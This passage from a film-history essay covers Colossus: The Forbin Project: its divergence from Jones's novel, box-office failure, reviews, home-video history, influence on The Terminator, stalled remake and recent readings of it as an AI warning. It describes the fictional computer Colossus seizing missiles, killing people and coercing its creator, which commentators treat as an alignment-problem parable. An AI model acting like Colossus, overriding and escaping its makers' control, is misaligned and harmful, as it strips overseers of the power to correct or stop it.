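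It is doubtful that Forbin can keep his word. Noessel compares him to an ant defying a person with a can of insecticide, and Wallace points out that the film ends before anyone can learn whether he means it. The last shots apparently show Forbin as Colossus sees him. The picture splits into four views of him from different cameras, multiplies into a grid and shrinks to a point.

In Jones's novel, Colossus wants its successor built on the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and orders the residents out. The film moves the site to Crete, which makes the eviction several times larger. The novel's ending is otherwise crueller. While Forbin and Colossus are debating its plans for improving mankind, he learns that it has detonated a sabotaged warhead in an American silo. As a further punishment, it fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In anguish, Forbin asks Colossus to kill him. It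 assures him that he will come to respect and even love it. He says "Never!", as he does in the film, but the novel then closes on "Never?"

Leaving out Los Angeles made the machine's case much stronger. A computer that had just destroyed a city of millions could not claim to have killed thousands to save millions, and few viewers would have stopped to consider the bargain. The film's Colossus even shows some restraint when Forbin asks if it will destroy a whole city because he refuses to go to bed, and it says no. Jones's question mark also weakens Forbin's defiance in a way the film does not. markk writes that by the start of the sequel, Forbin is serving Colossus and is reconciled to its rule.

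## Why did the film fail in cinemas, and how did its reputation recover?

Very few people saw the film in 1970. Universal premiered it at the Cinema Rendezvous in New York on 4 April. A month later, Universal opened it to the public there as a test, without publicity, under the title *The Forbin Project*. The film took $7,473 in its first week, and Universal withdrew it.

The film probably opened to the public on 4 May, the date TCM gives, since Vincent Canby's review ran in *The New York Times* the next day. Weiss gives the opening date as 8 April.

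Universal tried again in August at the Picwood Theatre in Los Angeles, under the new title *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In October it put the film on 37 screens in New York, where the film took a disappointing $150,000. That is about $4,000 a screen, little more than half of what one cinema had taken in a week in May with no advertising. The total was still enough for seventh place on the national chart in the trade paper *Variety*.

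By mid-October, *Variety* had counted $308,828 in ticket sales. This figure is often given as the film's total gross, but it covers only the cinemas that *Variety* tracked up to that date, so the real total must have been higher. The film still lost heavily. It had cost about $2 million, and even three times *Variety*'s figure would have been less than half of that, before cinemas took their share.

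### Why audiences stayed away

The title probably did some harm. The filmmakers had settled on *Colossus*, but Universal worried that people would expect a muscleman epic like Steve Reeves's *Hercules* (1958). *The Forbin Project* sounds more like a government programme, which suited the studio's sales slant, described as "Science-Fact" in a *Variety* headline that May. For the August release Universal put the old title in front of the new one, and Wallace thinks the result was worse than either. But the longer title contains the shorter one, so anyone who remembered the May reviews could have recognised the film. The changes look more like a sign of Universal's uncertainty about the film than a cause of its failure.

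*Closer Weekly*'s interview feature *Eric Braeden on How His Career Has Been Much More Than a Soap Opera* says Universal "essentially dumped" the film, apparently unsure how to market it. The posters support this. According to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Before Skynet and The Matrix, This 50-Year-Old Movie Predicted the Rise of AI*, most of them feature a minor character who is gunned down midway through, because his death is one of the few conventional action scenes. The rest of the film is largely people in a room talking to a news ticker, and though these scenes are gripping, they are hard to convey on a poster.

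Poor publicity explains the film's failure in the May test better than its failure in October, when it was showing all over New York. The TCM festival's programme note blames the lack of major stars and a premise ahead of its time. The premise is a weak explanation, since HAL in *2001* had already made a murderous computer famous. The lack of stars is more plausible. Chase had good artistic reasons for wanting an unknown actor as Forbin, but that left Universal with no name to advertise. *2001* had no big star either, but it had Kubrick's reputation and a spectacle that people went back to see.

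The bleak ending may have hurt word of mouth, but it can't have caused the failure by itself. *Beneath the Planet of the Apes* opened the same month, ended with the destruction of the Earth, and made money, though it was the sequel to a hit and had Charlton Heston in a supporting part.

Hollywood was in a severe slump at the time, and Braeden blames the economy for the film's failure. He told Weiss that it came out at "a very unpropitious time", when people had stopped going to cinemas and the studios had no money. But audiences still turned out for films they wanted to see, and Universal's own *Airport*, which opened that March, was one of the biggest hits of the year. The slump probably made the studio less willing to spend money rescuing a film that had started badly.

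During the shoot, Braeden recalled in the *Closer Weekly* interview, people at the studio who had never acknowledged him began greeting him by name, but they lost interest when the film flopped. Two offers of starring roles fell through because the studios were making so few films. His contract with Universal was exclusive and covered only films, which had seemed a coup when he signed it. With a child to support, he went back to guest parts on television, and in 1980 he joined the soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, which made him far better known than any film had. According to Weiss, Albert Broccoli, the producer of the James Bond films, also took Braeden to lunch with the idea of making him the next Bond, but dropped the idea on learning that he had a German passport.

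### Reviews and awards

Critics liked the film more than the public did. Canby wrote that it was no *Dr. Strangelove* but was "full of surprising moments of humor and intelligence". He recommended it to people who wanted to see a film but had no particular one in mind. The review was favourable, but it was unlikely to draw many people to the one cinema in New York showing the film.

Later critics had more reservations. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* called the film above-average science fiction and the script "literate and discreet", but thought it lacked an effective ending. Tom Milne of *Time Out* liked the beginning and little else. In the excerpt on Rotten Tomatoes, he calls the script "craven" and complains of "tiresome comic relief". The film's 89 per cent score on Rotten Tomatoes is based on only nine reviews, several of them from 2010 or later, so it is poor evidence of what critics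 thought in 1970.

Science-fiction fans liked the film early on. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *Possibly The Worst Year In Sci-Fi Cinema* (2022) cites fan magazines of the time. Richard E. Geis, in *Science Fiction Review*, thought the film was the only noteworthy science-fiction film of the year. Kay Anderson, in *Yandro*, preferred it to *2001* and reported that reviewers where she lived were calling it a masterpiece.

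The film was one of five finalists for the 1971 Hugo Award for Best Dramatic Presentation. Some pages about the film say it won, but the official list, The Hugo Awards' *1971 Hugo Awards*, records no winner. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos, and they can vote for "No Award" if they think nothing deserves the prize. The other finalists were a television film, a British film about famine, a comedy album and a rock album.

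Even the film's second place is disputed. According to File 770, a science-fiction fan news site, one standard list of Hugo results puts the film second to No Award. But Tony Lewis, who chaired the 1971 convention and counted the votes, told the site in 2009 that the rock album, Paul Kantner's *Blows Against the Empire*, had received more votes than any other nominee. Both accounts could be true, because voters rank the finalists. The album might have had the most first choices and then lost ground when lower preferences were counted.

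The result reflects the weak field at least as much as any dislike of this film. Fred Patten, another fan writer of the time, thought nothing on the shortlist deserved consideration. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog agrees that it was a terrible year, but calls this film the most redeemable of the five. It considers Braeden excellent and the supporting cast mostly filler.

By the end of the decade the film's admirers were making much larger claims for it. In 1979 the Saturn Awards, which honour science fiction, fantasy and horror, gave Stanley Chase a Golden Scroll of Merit. A year later *Cinefantastique*, a magazine devoted to those genres, ranked the film second among the best of the 1970s, behind *The Exorcist* but ahead of *Star Wars* and *Alien*. Its editor, Frederick S. Clarke, wrote that the film proved thoughtful science fiction "need not be obscure, esoteric, or boring", a remark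 that seems aimed at *2001*. The ranking was eccentric, but it shows how highly some specialists regarded a film that most people had never had a chance to see.

### Television, video and the missing edges of the picture

Most of the film's later audience saw it at home. According to Wallace, it went into television syndication after its cinema run. One of her readers saw it on television when he was young and suspects that it influenced a story he wrote in high school. A Los Angeles festival showed excerpts in a science-fiction marathon in March 1975, according to TCM. In June 1991 the cable channel Showtime showed the film at ten on a Monday morning, and a *Los Angeles Times* television listing called it "splendid".

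Universal released the film on videocassette in April 1988, at $59.99, and again in 1994. A LaserDisc followed in 1997 and an American DVD in 2004. The DVD was "pan and scan", meaning the studio had cropped the wide cinema picture to fill an old, nearly square television screen. The film's frame is 2.35 times as wide as it is high, so this cropping removes more than two-fifths of the image. This especially harms a film in which people in a large room argue with people on screens across the room.

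According to a notice on SF Station for a San Francisco showing of a 35-millimetre print, the film's fans had usually seen it on scarce laserdiscs and 16-millimetre prints. This scarcity helps explain why the film remained obscure despite its devoted following. Shout Factory released a restored widescreen Blu-ray in the United States in February 2018, almost 48 years after the premiere.

Cinemas have since revived it as a film about AI. Film Forum, a repertory cinema in New York, showed it four times in January 2025 as part of the series *AI from Metropolis to Ex Machina*, subtitled "How the Movies Have Been Warning Us for Nearly 100 Years". A man who saw the film in 1970, at eighteen, and again at Film Forum 55 years later wrote in a Rotten Tomatoes audience review that it held up.

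That spring it played at the TCM Classic Film Festival in Los Angeles, where Braeden appeared and Burtt and Barron explained the effects. I See a Dark Theater reports that its writer goes to Burtt and Barron's talks every year but had never heard of this film. She meant to leave after the introduction, but stayed when she saw how long the queue was. Some people in the queue had surely come for Braeden or the popular presenters, but the film itself engrossed her.

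### James Cameron and *The Terminator*

Many fans regard the film as a major inspiration for James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate mankind. The usual evidence is a story Braeden tells from the set of Cameron's *Titanic* (1997), in which he had a small part. After a scene with Leonardo DiCaprio, he heard someone say "Never!" and took it as criticism. It was Cameron, who explained that he was quoting the last line of *Colossus*.

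Braeden has told the story to Weiss, *Closer Weekly* and the festival audience, with small variations. If he remembers it correctly, Cameron knew *Colossus* well by the time he made *Titanic*. But *The Terminator* came out thirteen years earlier, and the anecdote doesn't show that Cameron had seen *Colossus* when he wrote the script, let alone that he took anything from it.

The two films are strongly alike. In both, America gives a computer control of its missiles and the computer uses them against people. But other writers had already used the idea. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), rival war computers merge and kill nearly everyone. That is closer to what Skynet does than anything Colossus does, because Colossus wants to rule people and so needs most of them alive. Colossus: The Forbin Project quite likely influenced Cameron, but the evidence is one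 actor's memory and a similar plot.

In his notes for the Film Forum series, which he programmed, Bruce Goldstein says he thinks *2001* began a cycle of films about hostile artificial minds that ran through *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *Westworld* to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. On that view, Kubrick deserves more of the credit for the cycle.

Steven Spielberg, then directing television at Universal, watched some of the shoot. The set was closed, and Braeden remembers asking who the stranger beside Sargent was.

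### The remake and the disappearing film

Universal and Imagine Entertainment announced a remake in April 2007, with Ron Howard as its likely director and Jason Rothenberg as the writer. Will Smith joined in 2010 to play Forbin. Blake Masters took over the script in 2011, followed in 2013 by Ed Solomon, who had written *Men in Black*. The project seems to have gone no further. Fromentin (2026) writes in *Ce thriller SF oublié sur l'IA a failli revenir avec Will Smith* that it was under consideration for a long time and then stalled.

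In 2010, the trade site Deadline described a proposed remake as a modern Frankenstein story about a misunderstood genius whose computer gives him power over the world. In the original, by contrast, Forbin loses even the power to choose his own breakfast. When Weiss asked Braeden what he would want from a remake, he said that Universal should "bloody well re-release" the original, with proper advertising this time.

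In March 2023 a video maker asked why the film had been "removed from all streaming platforms", and wondered whether Universal was secretly planning a remake, although the planned remake had been public knowledge for sixteen years. The video spread to message boards, where the story grew into a claim that somebody was erasing the film to hide its warning about AI. Wallace, who calls this "a very stupid, low-stakes conspiracy theory", traced the rumour back as far as the video but was not sure that it began there.

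She also gives a more ordinary explanation. A streaming service buys the right to show a film for a fixed period, and the film disappears from that service when the licence runs out. This often happens to older films. Universal does not seem to have been trying to bury the film's message. The Blu-ray had been on sale since 2018, and by September 2026 JustWatch, which tracks where films are available, listed the film on three American streaming services. Syfy, which then had the same parent company as Universal, published Weiss's interview on its website under a heading claiming that the film "first predicted the rise of AI", and included details of where to get a copy.

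### The film as a warning about AI

People have long read the film as a warning about machines. The 1991 *Los Angeles Times* listing connected it with a "chronic fear" that machines would enslave or destroy us. In the past two years, writers have begun to connect it with particular companies and events.

In *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (CrimeReads, 2 December 2026), Keith Roysdon starts from a post that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, made on 8 September. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that they were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Executives at some of the largest AI companies soon echoed him and called for government oversight and a slower race.

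Roysdon is most struck by the boy in the Colossus T-shirt, apparently a fan, and points out that somebody must be making and selling the shirts. He guesses that the AI companies have nice T-shirts too. The comparison works well for public enthusiasm but less well for the people building the machines, because the film has nobody like Coxon. Forbin's colleagues celebrate when Colossus starts up, and Bridges had removed the doubts that Jones gave Forbin.

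In *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic '70s Thriller*, written for the film's anniversary, Hill doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive and is more interested in the software that governments already use to choose targets for military strikes and deportations. Such programs can have an acceptable rate of civilian deaths built into them, and the people who act on the results can then blame the computer. Hill also picks out a line that most writers don't mention. When an adviser calls Colossus "he", the President jokingly replies, "Don't personalize it. The next stop is deification", and in Jones's sequel people do worship Colossus.

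Wallace, writing in July 2026, comes close to Hill's view but objects to treating the film as a specific warning against AI. She compares this to calling *Jurassic Park* a warning against genetic research, or *Jaws* a warning against swimming in the ocean. The *Jaws* comparison is a little unfair, since the shark isn't man-made. Wallace thinks the motives of Colossus's makers make the project a bad idea even before Colossus disobeys anyone. She does accept that one of the film's lessons is that people shouldn't build machines they can't control or turn off.

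Christopher Noessel had earlier argued on Sci-fi Interfaces that the film illustrates the alignment problem better than *The Terminator* does. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting a capable AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and not merely what they specified. Skynet becomes an enemy, whereas Colossus can claim to be doing its job. The podcast The Next Reel offers the same reading under the heading "The Machine That Did Exactly What It Was Asked".

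Most of these writers are critics and entertainment journalists, but Pynadath, of the University of Southern California, worked on AI himself. He wrote *Evil AI @ The Movies* long before the present alarm about AI. Among the jokes, he asked one sensible question: why would the Air Force fund a program intended to put the whole military out of work? He also joked that, in a film full of AI researchers' nightmares, the most frightening thing was that the technicians could not drink coffee near the computers.
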